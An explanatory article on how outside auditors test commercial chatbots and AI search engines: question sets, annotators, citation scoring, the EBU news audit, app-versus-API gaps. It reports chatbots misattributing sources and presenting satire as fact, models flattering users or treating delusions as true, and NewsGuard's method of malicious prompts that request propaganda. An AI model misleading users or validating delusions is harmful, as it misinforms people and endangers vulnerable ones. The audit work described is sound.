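# Human auditing of commercial AI products: questions, annotators and the limits of outside evidence

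## What a human audit of an AI product is

In a third-party audit of an AI product, people who neither built the product nor work for its maker test it by a stated method and publish their results. The auditors typically put together a set of questions, called the query set, and type them into a public chatbot or AI search engine. People called annotators then rate each answer using a rubric, a list of criteria with a rating scale. The auditors have black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and read outputs. Universities, broadcasters, fact-checkers and child-safety groups have all run such tests, and their percentages are widely cited in news reports and in arguments over regulation.

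Not everyone would call such a test an audit. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, set out the older convention. A company performs a first-party audit on its own products. A contractual partner, or a firm that partner hires, performs a second-party audit. Third-party auditors are ostensibly independent and usually work to existing standards. Tests by journalists, academics and non-profits are "not conventionally considered audits", although Raji and colleagues credit such outsiders with some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic harm. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts journalists and non-profits as third-party auditors so long as the organisation under audit has not hired them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reserve the word for work that rests on "deep, secure access to non-public information",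 a definition that hardly any public test of a chatbot would meet. The broad sense is the practical one for products on sale, but the objection to it has some force, because "audit" comes from accountancy and suggests that the auditor has inspected internal records, while an outside tester of a chatbot sees only its answers.

A developer's own testers can inspect the model, study real traffic and run their tests before release. But they work for the company that wants to release the model, and that company decides what to publish. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes internal audits as important for quality control but lacking credibility with the public, which does not see them as independent.

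### Product and model

A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of tasks, often with an answer key, that researchers run on a model, meaning the trained network. The product people use combines a model with search tools, hidden instructions, filters, settings and an interface. Researchers often run benchmarks through an API, the programming interface that software uses to send requests to a model, and so bypass much of the product.

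In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. In early March, the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to cut long waits. Later that month, it shipped a bug that made the program discard its earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had sat idle for an hour. In April, it added a hidden instruction to keep replies short, which a later test showed lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. The API was unaffected, so a researcher who benchmarked the models through it would have found nothing wrong, even though users had good reason to complain. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the faults at first either.

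*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system. Third-party audits of products help fill that gap because outsiders can test only the system as a whole.

### Two audits, in 2023 and 2025

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) tested whether readers could check the answers of four AI search engines that write a reply and attach numbered links to it. Between late February and late March 2023, the three Stanford researchers put 1,450 queries each to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. They measured citation recall, the share of an answer's factual statements that its citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Recall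 averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%. Neither number measures whether the answers are true, since a correct sentence with no link counts against recall. Annotators still rated the answers 4.50 out of 5 for usefulness, and the answers that seemed most helpful often had the worst citations.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published the other audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in October 2025. In it, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The Finnish broadcaster took part in two languages, so there were 23 sets of answers, with up to 2,760 answers in total. Refusals, failed attempts and absent reviewers reduced this to 2,709. The 271 journalists who worked on the ratings found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was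 the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

The Stanford figure of 51.5% and the broadcasters' figure of 45% aren't directly comparable, because the first is the share of sentences that passed and the second is the share of whole answers that failed in at least one way. A ten-sentence answer that badly misquoted a minister once would count among the 45%, even if the rest of it was sound.

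Both figures are also dated, and neither audit is evidence of how these companies' products perform in late 2026. Liu and colleagues left ChatGPT out because it gave no in-line citations in early 2023; two years later, the broadcasters were assessing its sources. The broadcasters gathered their answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, when the free ChatGPT ran by default on GPT-4o. By 16 October, days before the report came out, OpenAI had moved it to GPT-5. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure in July 2026, thirteen months after the broadcasters gathered their last answer.

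### One question, from choice to headline

The steps from a question to a published percentage are easiest to follow with one example. Liu and colleagues illustrate their method with the question "What are the latest discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope?"

Auditors first have to choose the questions to put to the product. For example, they might choose one that a curious person could plausibly ask, where that person probably could not spot a wrong answer. If they choose questions that few users would ask, the final percentage will be a poor measure of how the product performs in ordinary use.

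The auditor then puts the question to the product. The Stanford team opened a separate browser session for every query, so that earlier searches could not influence the reply, and took the first complete answer. The broadcasters also opened a new chat each time, but they put a request before the question, such as "Use NPR sources where possible", to see how the assistants handled their own journalism. A setting, a login or an extra phrase can produce an answer that the usual user would not have received.

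The auditor saves the answer's text, its links, where each link appears and the date. Without this record, nobody can recheck a rating later, because the product may answer differently the next time. The broadcasters' journalists had instructions to judge each answer by the facts on the day it was given, so that later developments would not count against the assistant.

Now a person judges. The telescope answer had three sentences:

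- The opening sentence, on what the telescope is designed to do, carried no link.
- The next one credited Webb with the first direct image of an exoplanet and with a picture of the Pillars of Creation, and it had two links. A NASA page reported that researchers had used Webb to confirm an exoplanet, which is a different achievement, so it gave no support. A CNN page covered the Pillars only, so it gave partial support.
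- The last sentence, about a future study of an interstellar object, had one link, to a NASA page that supported it fully.

An annotator in a hurry would see "Webb", "first" and "exoplanet" on the NASA page and might well pass the false claim.

One sentence in three has full support, so recall is 33%. One link in three counts toward precision, so precision is also 33%. The CNN page doesn't count because the two links cited for its sentence, taken together, don't fully support it. The auditors then average the results over thousands of answers, which can hide large differences between products. Average recall was 51.5%, but perplexity.ai scored 68.7% and YouChat 11.1%.

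The last part of an audit is the claim made from its results. The EBU headlined its press release with the statement that assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time". The journalists had recorded significant issues of any kind, including the lack of a direct source, so the EBU claimed more than they had measured.

### Why people still do the judging

An automated grader, a language model that judges answers in place of a person, is cheaper and faster than human annotators. The Stanford annotators needed about four minutes for each answer, and some of the broadcasters' journalists reported that a single answer could take hours.

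The time human auditors spend on each answer lets them check its sources properly. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, the reply relied on a Radio France segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts". The link led to a video from a British newspaper that contained none of the information. The segment was satire, but Gemini presented its jokes as fact and attributed them to Radio France. A Radio France journalist knew the programme and could immediately tell how serious the error was.

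The rating also depends on a judgement about readers. In the broadcasters' rubric, an inaccuracy is significant if it "could materially mislead the reader" and minor if it would not. Journalists make such judgements in their work, but they will not all reach the same conclusion.

A language model with web access can also open links, and a good one might have recognised the satire. To find out how often it would, somebody has to compare its verdicts with those of careful people on the same answers. This is perhaps the strongest reason to keep people involved in audits, because without human ratings, one language model's approval of another's answer is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues released their annotations, so anyone who builds a citation grader can run it on the same answers and count the disagreements.

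Few auditors expect to keep working entirely by hand. The EBU concedes that its method depends too heavily on journalists to become a regular benchmark. Common Sense Media, an American child-safety group, uses human experts for its assessments but plans to turn these assessments into repeatable automated tests over time.

### Who carries out the audits

Academics audited commercial face-analysis products well before chatbots, and the Stanford audit follows in that tradition. Their subjects in 2026 include medicine. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports on a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic".

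Newsrooms that audit AI products have reporters who check claims every day. They also have a stake in the result, since AI assistants compete with them for readers, but that does not determine their findings. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested how six chatbots and four search engines handled propaganda from China, Iran and Russia. One of the 30 questions asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

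Fact-checking charities do similar work. Staff at Full Fact, a British charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and annotated the answers to 22 of those questions by hand for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026). Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive civic questions. But several gave out-of-date facts as current, or presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

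Audits by consumer and child-safety groups tend to end with a verdict for buyers. In October 2026, Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated OpenAI's new version of ChatGPT for teenagers an "Unacceptable Risk", after tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after its launch. Some protections held, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. But testers who explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating reported that no alert reached the linked parent accounts. A benchmark of the model alone could not have found this, because parental alerts exist only in the product. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and said the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work.

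*Can AI be Auditable?* also lists professional bodies, such as audit firms and standards organisations, among those who carry out external audits. It is hard to find a public, question-by-question test of a chatbot by one of these bodies in 2026. AI auditing is also not yet an established profession. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still calling for a scheme to accredit auditors of the most advanced AI systems.

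## Where the test questions come from

Outside auditors can't see what people ask an AI product the way the company can, so they have to collect or write their own questions. The questions they choose limit what they can claim. To estimate how often a product fails in ordinary use, they need questions like the ones users ask, in roughly the same proportions. A few targeted questions are enough to show that a product can fail in a particular way, but the failure rate on those questions doesn't show how often the product fails in ordinary use.

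### Real searches and conversations

Records of real searches come close to ordinary use. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches published by Google, between 13 March and 21 April 2026, to study AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google puts above its search results. A summary appeared for 13.7% of the searches. The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest, which implies that only about one search in thirteen was a question.

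Auditors tend to type full questions, so they see far more of Google's AI summaries than most searchers do. In NPR and NewsGuard's propaganda test, a summary appeared for 27 of the 30 questions, according to Abu-Fadel in the trade publication The Media Copilot. The testers could judge the quality of those summaries, but they could not tell from their questions how often people see one. Xu and colleagues could estimate that, at least for trending searches. Trending lists favour newly popular topics and probably underrepresent what people look up all year round.

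People also write differently to a chatbot than to a search box, so some auditors start from conversations that users have contributed to research. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) estimated how often four AI search engines cite web pages written by AI. They started from Search Arena, a public dataset of 24,069 interactions that 11,650 people in 136 countries had with AI search systems in spring 2025. An AI-text detector flagged about 16% of the pages the four engines cited.

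The researchers discarded most of the conversation data. They removed creative requests and malformed messages, kept only English, and split conversations into single messages, which left 11,185 different questions. Software sorted these into 76 topics. Eight of the topics concerned politics or health, and they contained 1,325 questions. The researchers then dropped questions that weren't relevant to the United States, including "Why is Taiwan a country?", and had 432 left. They had also planned to cover the environment but found only questions about the weather, so the other 280 questions in their final set of 712 had to come from elsewhere.

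It helps that real people wrote the 432 questions, but the questions are no longer typical of what Search Arena's users asked, let alone of what chatbot users in general ask. Each question was also given to the products without the messages that came before it, so the audit can't show how citations change over a conversation.

### Stanford's twelve groups

For variety, Liu and colleagues at Stanford drew their 1,450 questions at random from twelve groups, taking 150 from each of five and 100 from each of the other seven. These sizes made the groups easy to compare but did not reflect how often people ask each kind of question.

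| Group | Example | Questions | Average citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford essay questions | Should wealth be inheritable? | 150 | 44.3% |
| Debate questions by a language model | Should controversial opinions be censored on social media? | 150 | 47.9% |
| Old Reddit questions | Why is a circle 360 degrees and not 100 degrees? | 150 | 48.5% |
| Live Reddit questions | where does the deleted data go | 150 | 46.0% |
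| How-to searches | ways to stop stressing over exam results | 150 | 52.5% |
| Google searches, answer in a paragraph, short answer exists | who wrote the song god your mama and me | 100 | 65.9% |
| Google searches, answer in a paragraph, no short answer | where did knock on wood superstition come from | 100 | 59.7% |
| Google searches, answer in a list, short answer exists | what is the most nominated film for the oscars | 100 | 63.5% |
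| Google searches, answer in a list, no short answer | is all of florida in the same time zone | 100 | 53.9% |
| Google searches, answer in a table, short answer exists | how many episodes are there in quantum leap | 100 | 60.8% |
| Google searches, answer in a table, no short answer | michael jordan career high against every nba team | 100 | 47.1% |
| Google searches with no marked answer | what does the x card mean in uno | 100 | 53.4% |

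The essay questions come from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. For the debate questions, the researchers repeatedly showed an OpenAI model ten sample questions and had it write more until they had 150 new ones, then removed anything inappropriate by hand. The how-to searches began as titles of articles on WikiHow, a site of practical instructions. When the researchers entered the titles unchanged, the products largely copied or paraphrased WikiHow. They therefore had the same OpenAI model turn the titles into searches, such as "cut avocado" for "How to Cut An Avocado".

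The seven Google groups come from NaturalQuestions, a dataset of Google searches paired with answers from Wikipedia. A "long answer" is the paragraph, list or table that contains the information, and a "short answer" is a few words within it, such as a name or a number. Some searches have neither type of answer.

Recall averaged 63.4% across the three groups of questions with short answers and 44.3% on the essay questions. Liu and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on what the products can find. No web page directly answers "Could the EU learn anything from the Roman Empire?", so a product has to write its own sentences, often without a supporting citation. Essay questions therefore test what a product does when no page has the answer, which simple factual searches would miss, although few people put exam questions to a search engine.

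An overall score is a weighted average: multiply each group's recall by its share of the questions, then add up the results. With Stanford's own shares, the table gives 52.6%, about a point above the published 51.5%, probably because of how the researchers pooled the answers. Other shares give quite different results:

- The seven Google groups alone, in equal parts, give 57.8%.
- The five other groups alone give 47.8%.
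- Four short-answer searches for every essay question give 59.6%.
- Four essay questions for every short-answer search give 48.1%.

All these figures describe the same products in the same weeks. An auditor could raise or lower the headline figure by ten points without changing any ratings.

The mix of questions can also change which product wins, so a company could get a flattering comparison by choosing questions that suit its product. On searches with a short answer, perplexity.ai averaged 83.3% recall, compared with 72.5% for NeevaAI. On live Reddit questions, NeevaAI led with 61.6%, followed by Bing Chat at 59.9% and perplexity.ai at 58.1%.

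However the twelve question groups are weighted, the four products' average share of fully supported statements falls between 44.3% and 65.9%, so at least a third of their statements lacked full support. YouChat's share was no higher than 31.6% in any group. Precision varied less with the question, with group averages from 67.8% to 81.5%. The Stanford audit is good evidence that weak citation was widespread in early 2023, but much weaker evidence of how often ordinary users encountered it.

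### Old questions and live ones

Old forum questions are flawed as test material because people have already answered them online. The Stanford team's old Reddit questions all dated from before July 2018 and came from Explain Like I'm Five, a forum where people ask for simple explanations. An AI search engine could find the original thread, copy the replies and look better than it would on a new question.

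To see whether this leak mattered, Liu and colleagues also monitored the forum's feed and sent each new question to the four products within five minutes of its posting, before a search engine could have indexed the thread. The products cited the forum in 17.6% of their answers to the old questions and in under 1% for the new ones. They were therefore finding the old threads, but they scored about the same on both sets. Recall was 48.5% on the old questions and about 46% on the new ones, and precision differed by less than two points.

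The reason seems to be that the products spread their citations over several pages. Links to the forum made up 6.0% of the citations in answers to old questions. Answers that did cite the forum used it for an average of 1.14 statements out of 3.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that the products may have had trouble recognising that one page was far more relevant than the others.

This is reassuring for a test of citations, but less so for a test of whether answers are correct, where one copied reply could turn a wrong answer into a right one. The old and live groups also contained different questions, so a difference in difficulty could have hidden part of the effect. The live questions from 2023 are now old too, so anyone who reuses them will have to check for leaks again.

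### Thirty questions for 22 broadcasters

The broadcasters' audit also began with real searches. The BBC supplied a long list of its audience's top search questions, and the EBU added its own data. The organisers kept the wording people had used. They then chose the 30 questions that the most broadcasters had covered, so that the assistants would have that journalism to draw on. They ignored difficulty, and the EBU stresses that this was "not adversarial testing", meaning that nobody picked questions to make the assistants fail. The set included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

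This way of choosing questions favours big international stories with plenty of coverage. An assistant has much less coverage to draw on when someone asks about a hospital closure in a small town. Some broadcasters added questions on local and national issues, and their journalists reviewed 353 answers, but the EBU left these answers out of its headline figures because each broadcaster had chosen different questions.

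Coordinating 22 organisations takes time, so the organisers had to settle the questions further in advance than the BBC had in its earlier solo study. By the time the broadcasters collected the answers, most of the stories were no longer breaking news. The EBU admits that assistants are known to struggle with developing stories, and that its question set was less likely to include them.

The results for single questions suggest how much the choice of questions matters. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and 47% of answers to "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", but in only 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The headline figure of 45% would probably have been higher if the set had included more breaking news, and lower if it had been full of settled facts.

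### "Use NPR sources where possible"

The broadcasters began each question with a request that the audiences had not typed. NPR's version of one prompt was "Use NPR sources where possible. Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Most people probably don't ask for news this way, though the broadcasters did not mark an assistant down for using other sources.

The request seems to have affected Gemini much more than the others. The journalists found wrong or uncheckable claims about sources in 54% of Gemini's answers, and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. For example, when the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini said it was listing the key factors "according to CBC News" but gave five links, none to CBC. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have met the request only by naming the broadcaster, without linking to its articles.

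That is plausible, but the audit had no answers to the same questions asked without the request, so it can't show how much of the 54% the request caused. The request also can't easily explain all of Gemini's sourcing problems, since 42% of its answers had no direct link to any source.

Gemini's sourcing problems raised the audit's headline figure considerably. The journalists found a significant issue of some kind in 76% of Gemini's answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three. Without Gemini, the overall figure drops from 45% to about 34%. But Gemini had the fewest significant issues with factual accuracy, at 14% of answers compared with 16% to 20% for the others, so the 76% does not measure how often it got the news wrong.

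A few errors would have been very unlikely without the request. The Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's site and concluded that, according to the site, Musk had not. ChatGPT falsely told the German broadcaster ZDF that ZDF had no information about the World Cup.

Requests for a named broadcaster's reporting were still fair to test. Some people trust a particular broadcaster and may ask for its work by name, and an assistant that invents an attribution misleads them and damages the broadcaster. But the sourcing results come from requests that named a broadcaster, and the EBU's headline left out that condition.

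### Questions written from the day's news

An auditor who has a language model write the questions can keep up with breaking news. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, did this for 14 days from 9 February 2026. Each day they collected the top 15 stories from each of six BBC services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish). Google's Gemini 3 Flash turned the stories into 25 multiple-choice questions per service each day, or 2,100 in total. Six models from four companies answered them with web search switched on, typically within a day of publication. A program compared each chosen letter with the answer key, so the main test needed no annotators.

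Four of the six models got more than 90% right, led by Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6% and xAI's Grok 4 at 95.0%. GPT-5 got 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini got 69.0%. These are strong results on events only hours old, and the questions were much more recent than the broadcasters'.

However, the top-scoring model had also written the questions, and a model may find its own phrasing easier to follow. Suzgun and colleagues advise against reading much into gaps of about a point among the top scores. They corrected four faulty entries in the answer key but left other doubtful cases in. One article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles, while the usual figure of 4,096 kilometres pointed to a different option. The researchers scored such questions as written, so a model could lose a mark for giving a more precise answer than the article.

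The answer key also treats one news story as the truth. A BBC Hindi article gave Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while English-language shipping reports gave 10–12%. A model that relied on the shipping reports got the question wrong, though many readers would have accepted its answer. In about a third of all errors, the model had found a relevant source with different details. The audit is therefore a better test of whether a model can find the facts in a particular story than of how often it would misinform someone.

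The choice of stories also affected the comparison between languages. The models averaged 79% on Hindi questions and 89–91% in each of the other languages. BBC Hindi carried more local, transport and education stories, and the models scored lower on these topics in every language. This explains part of the gap, but the models still scored lower in Hindi when the researchers compared only education stories. The researchers think poor search coverage of Hindi pages matters more than the mix of stories.

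### Multiple choice and free response

The test questions come with five possible answers, which people don't supply when they ask a chatbot about the news. These options help a model in at least two ways, by giving it a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly and by showing what kind of detail is needed. Even with web search off, the models got 51–61% of the English questions right.

Suzgun and colleagues measured the effect of giving answer options by asking one day's questions, from 6 April 2026, with and without them. Three language models graded the written answers. Across 850 pairs, accuracy was 86.9% with the options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on the grader. The weakest model, GPT-4o mini, lost 22 percentage points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost only 11. The models' ranking did not change.

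The multiple-choice scores are reasonable evidence of which model was better at this task, but they overstate how often a user would have got a correct answer. Even the lower figures may be too high, because each question stated the date and asked for one precise detail, and people's questions are usually vaguer.

### Questions with a false premise

People also make mistakes when they ask questions, such as mixing up names and dates or repeating a rumour as if it were true. To test how models handle these mistakes, Suzgun and colleagues took real news stories from four days and had Gemini 3 Flash write questions that each changed one fact. In one story, the BBC reported that the Center for Progressive Reform had found that the White House had begun or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question asked for the percentage "according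 to the Heritage Foundation" instead. One option was 53%, and a sixth option let the model say it had too little information.

The researchers asked each of four models 100 questions that contained a false premise. The models had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. On these, Grok 4 fell to 70%, Gemini 3 Pro to about 55%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 46% and GPT-5 to 19%, barely better than choosing among six options at random.

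Those scores don't measure how often a model flagged or corrected a false premise in its reasoning. Claude did so for 78% of the false premises, but often picked a wrong option anyway. Grok did so for only 59%, yet had the best score. GPT-5 did so for just 36% and also scored badly. In a normal chat, a reader might have found Claude's warning more useful than a correct answer from Grok.

Suzgun and colleagues call their results "suggestive probes" of how robust the models are, and say that they don't directly measure routine behaviour. They also describe false premises as the kind of mistake that real users routinely make. Both can be true, but they did not measure how often users make such mistakes or check whether real mistakes are as subtle as the ones they tested. A question that attributes a correct statistic to the wrong think tank is a hard case, and a model could get it wrong while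 handling cruder errors well.

The NPR test suggests that this happens. Its questions also contained false claims, taken from propaganda that had circulated between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots failed to challenge the claim in only 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. Newer products may explain part of the difference from the February audit, and the two teams scored answers differently. But the type of falsehood probably matters too. Fact-checkers often address propaganda that has spread widely, and a chatbot can find their work, whereas nobody had debunked an error that Gemini 3 Flash had just made up. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest.

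### Innocent, leading and malicious users

NewsGuard, which helped NPR write its questions, goes further in its own regular audits of chatbots. It asks about each false claim as three types of user might. An innocent user asks neutrally whether the claim is true. A second user asks a leading question, which takes the claim for granted and requests more detail. A malicious user asks for help spreading the claim, for example by having the chatbot write a news article about it.

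Critics object that leading and malicious prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods, and so make chatbots look worse than they are in everyday use. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* answers that this is "a feature, not a bug", because some people use chatbots to confirm what they already believe and propagandists use AI. The company cites the Pravda Network, a pro-Russian operation that published 3.6 million articles in 2024, many of them AI-generated, to spread 207 false claims.

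The reply shows that such users exist, but the critics are disputing how many there are. An invented chatbot might repeat a false claim for 5% of innocent prompts, 20% of leading ones and 65% of malicious ones. If an auditor uses equal numbers of each, the overall failure rate is 30%. If 95 of every 100 real users send innocent prompts, four send leading ones and one sends malicious ones, the rate in real use is about 6%. The chatbot is the same in both cases, as Stanford's four products were under every mix of questions.

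Malicious prompts are worth testing even if few users send them, because one propagandist with a compliant chatbot can reach thousands of readers who never used it. But the results shouldn't be averaged with those from innocent prompts, because they measure different failures. A chatbot that writes propaganda on request has failed to prevent misuse, but it hasn't misinformed the user, as it does when it answers a neutral question falsely. Someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot's answers needs the rate of false answers to innocent prompts, while a regulator worried about propaganda would look first at the failure rate on malicious ones.

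Google made a similar objection to the NPR test, calling its questions "rare" and not representative of what people search for. Google may well be right, and it is one of the few organisations with the search records needed to measure how rare the questions are.

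## Which version of the product was tested, and how long the result holds

Auditors have to choose which version of a product to test. ChatGPT comes as a free app, several paid plans, a website that works without logging in, and a set of models that programmers can call directly. The version, settings, country and date can all change the answers, so an audit's result applies to the combination the auditors tested. The result also goes out of date, because companies update their products without changing the names.

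### Free, paid and default versions

The broadcasters tested the free versions of the four assistants with default settings, including the default model. The EBU explained that most people probably used the assistants this way, and that people who don't pay should also get accurate news. Both are good reasons, but the choice limits the 45% figure to free products. A newsroom that pays for a stronger model can't take that figure as its own error rate.

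Liu and colleagues similarly kept Bing Chat's default conversation style, "Balanced", so their results don't cover people who had switched to another style.

Even a default version can be hard to identify. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues asked ChatGPT for shopping advice without logging in (*If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, 2026). The website did not show which model wrote the answers. When the researchers asked, ChatGPT named GPT-5.6 Luna, but they could not verify this, and a chatbot can be wrong about which model it runs on.

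### The app and the programming interface

Many researchers test through the programming interface, or API, instead of the app. The API lets them name the model they want, fix its settings and send thousands of questions overnight. Testing an app is much slower, and the company's terms may forbid automated use. But the API's answers can differ from the app's, so API results may not apply to the app.

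*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, used through paid accounts, with the closest matching model in each company's API. The researchers ran the tests between March and May 2026, using questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as maths, general knowledge, social bias and flattery. They turned off memory, and web search where they could, and opened a new chat for every question. They sent each question to the app and the API within seconds of each other, and ran the whole test five times.

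All seven versions scored higher through the API than in the app, by 3.4 percentage points on average. GPT-5.4 Thinking had the largest average gap, 4.6 points, about the same as the average difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 on the same tests. Some gaps on single benchmarks were much larger. In the app, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points lower on a test of whether a model sides with whoever is describing a quarrel.

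Testing in the app instead of through the API could also change which product scored higher. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API, but in the app Haiku scored slightly higher, by 89.0% to 88.3%. Such reversals were most common where scores were close. On a knowledge test with scores from about 12% to 63%, the rankings of the seven versions in the app and the API were almost identical. On another, where every version scored between 92% and 96%, the two rankings were almost unrelated. An API test can therefore separate a strong product from a weak one, but it is unreliable for measuring small differences between good ones.

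Companies don't reveal exactly which model writes each reply in an app. Part of the gap between app and API scores may therefore come from different models rather than from the hidden instructions and filters that the app adds. Either way, the API score is misleading for someone who wants to know how the app performs.

Wang and colleagues also tried to make the API behave like the app. For five of the versions, they added hidden instructions that people had published online. Repeated answers then varied about as much as they did in the app. But the average accuracy gap between the app and the API for these five, regardless of which did better, only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the randomness settings didn't significantly affect accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning did so in only one of eight trials. So auditors can't yet reproduce the app by adjusting the API.

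The sources a product shows can differ even more than its accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put 117 real users' shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini, and sent each question to the API a fraction of a second after the app had replied. On average, 12.0% of the websites that appeared with either answer appeared with both for ChatGPT, and 14.8% for Gemini. Two answers that list five websites each and have one in common would overlap by 11% on this measure. Two replies from the same app would also differ somewhat, so the API doesn't account for all of the difference. Still, annotators who checked citations from the API would mostly be reading different web pages from the ones users see.

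The app sometimes behaves better than the API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from October 2025 of how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. A language model played the user, and research assistants pasted its messages into the app by hand, for 20 turns per conversation. With GPT-4o, the API produced nearly twice as much harmful behaviour (such as flattery or treating a delusion as true) as the app, and the app suggested outside help 40 times as often as the API. With GPT-5, the app did slightly worse than the API.

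These ratios are rough, since each combination of model and route had only 14 conversations, but they show how an API test can distort a comparison over time. In the app, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. The difference was larger through the API, so an auditor who used only the API would have overstated how much ChatGPT's users gained from the new model.

In their 2026 news audit, Suzgun and colleagues tested models through APIs with each company's own web search switched on, which is more than a bare model but not the public app. They introduce the audit as a test of the systems that the public uses, including "the web interfaces", but they list API names for all the models and report sending their API queries from servers in the United States.

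This matters for their claim that the most widely used chatbot was also the least accurate of the leading models. They tested GPT-5, released in August 2025, through the API in February 2026, when OpenAI had already released GPT-5.2. The ChatGPT app may have done better or worse than the 85.0% they measured.

### One answer or several

A chatbot can answer the same question differently a minute later. In the test by Wang and colleagues, two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time in the app and 96.9% of the time through the API. The two ChatGPT versions were the least consistent, at about 91% in the app.

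Most of those questions had short answers that were clearly right or wrong, but advice can vary more. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked each shopping question three times, about two hours apart. For 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the AI product, some answers called an item the "best" and others did not. The answers differed less often on whether to recommend anything at all, for 11% to 13% of the questions.

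The Stanford team took only the first answer to each query, and each broadcaster collected one answer per question from each assistant. This does little harm to an average over hundreds of questions, because lucky and unlucky answers roughly cancel out.

Variation between a chatbot's answers to the same question is a bigger problem for claims about a single question than for averages. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer one time in three, an auditor who asks once will miss the danger two times in three, but one who asks five times will miss it only about 13% of the time. Each repeat takes annotators' time that could have gone to a new question. Auditors who want a good average should usually add questions, and those looking for rare but serious failures should repeat them.

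### Sessions, countries and languages

Separate browser sessions and new chats are a sensible starting point because they make a test easier to repeat. But they can't show how the product responds to the many people who have used the same account for years with its memory switched on. NewsGuard lists conversation history, subscription, location and language among the reasons why people who repeat its tests get different results.

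A test with one question per chat also misses changes during a conversation. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often in the app. GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, with a peak at the fourth turn, while GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern is probably better for someone whose delusion is getting worse, but an auditor who read only the first reply would have preferred GPT-4o.

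Search results depend on where a request comes from. Suzgun and colleagues sent their Hindi questions from American servers, and they warn that this may have pushed the models towards English-language pages. They explain the low Hindi scores largely by the models' reliance on such pages, so someone asking from Delhi might have seen a smaller gap.

The language of the test also affects how products compare. GPT-5 scored 13 points lower in Hindi than in English, while Gemini 3 Flash scored less than 7 points lower. An English-only audit would have understated the gap between the two for Hindi speakers.

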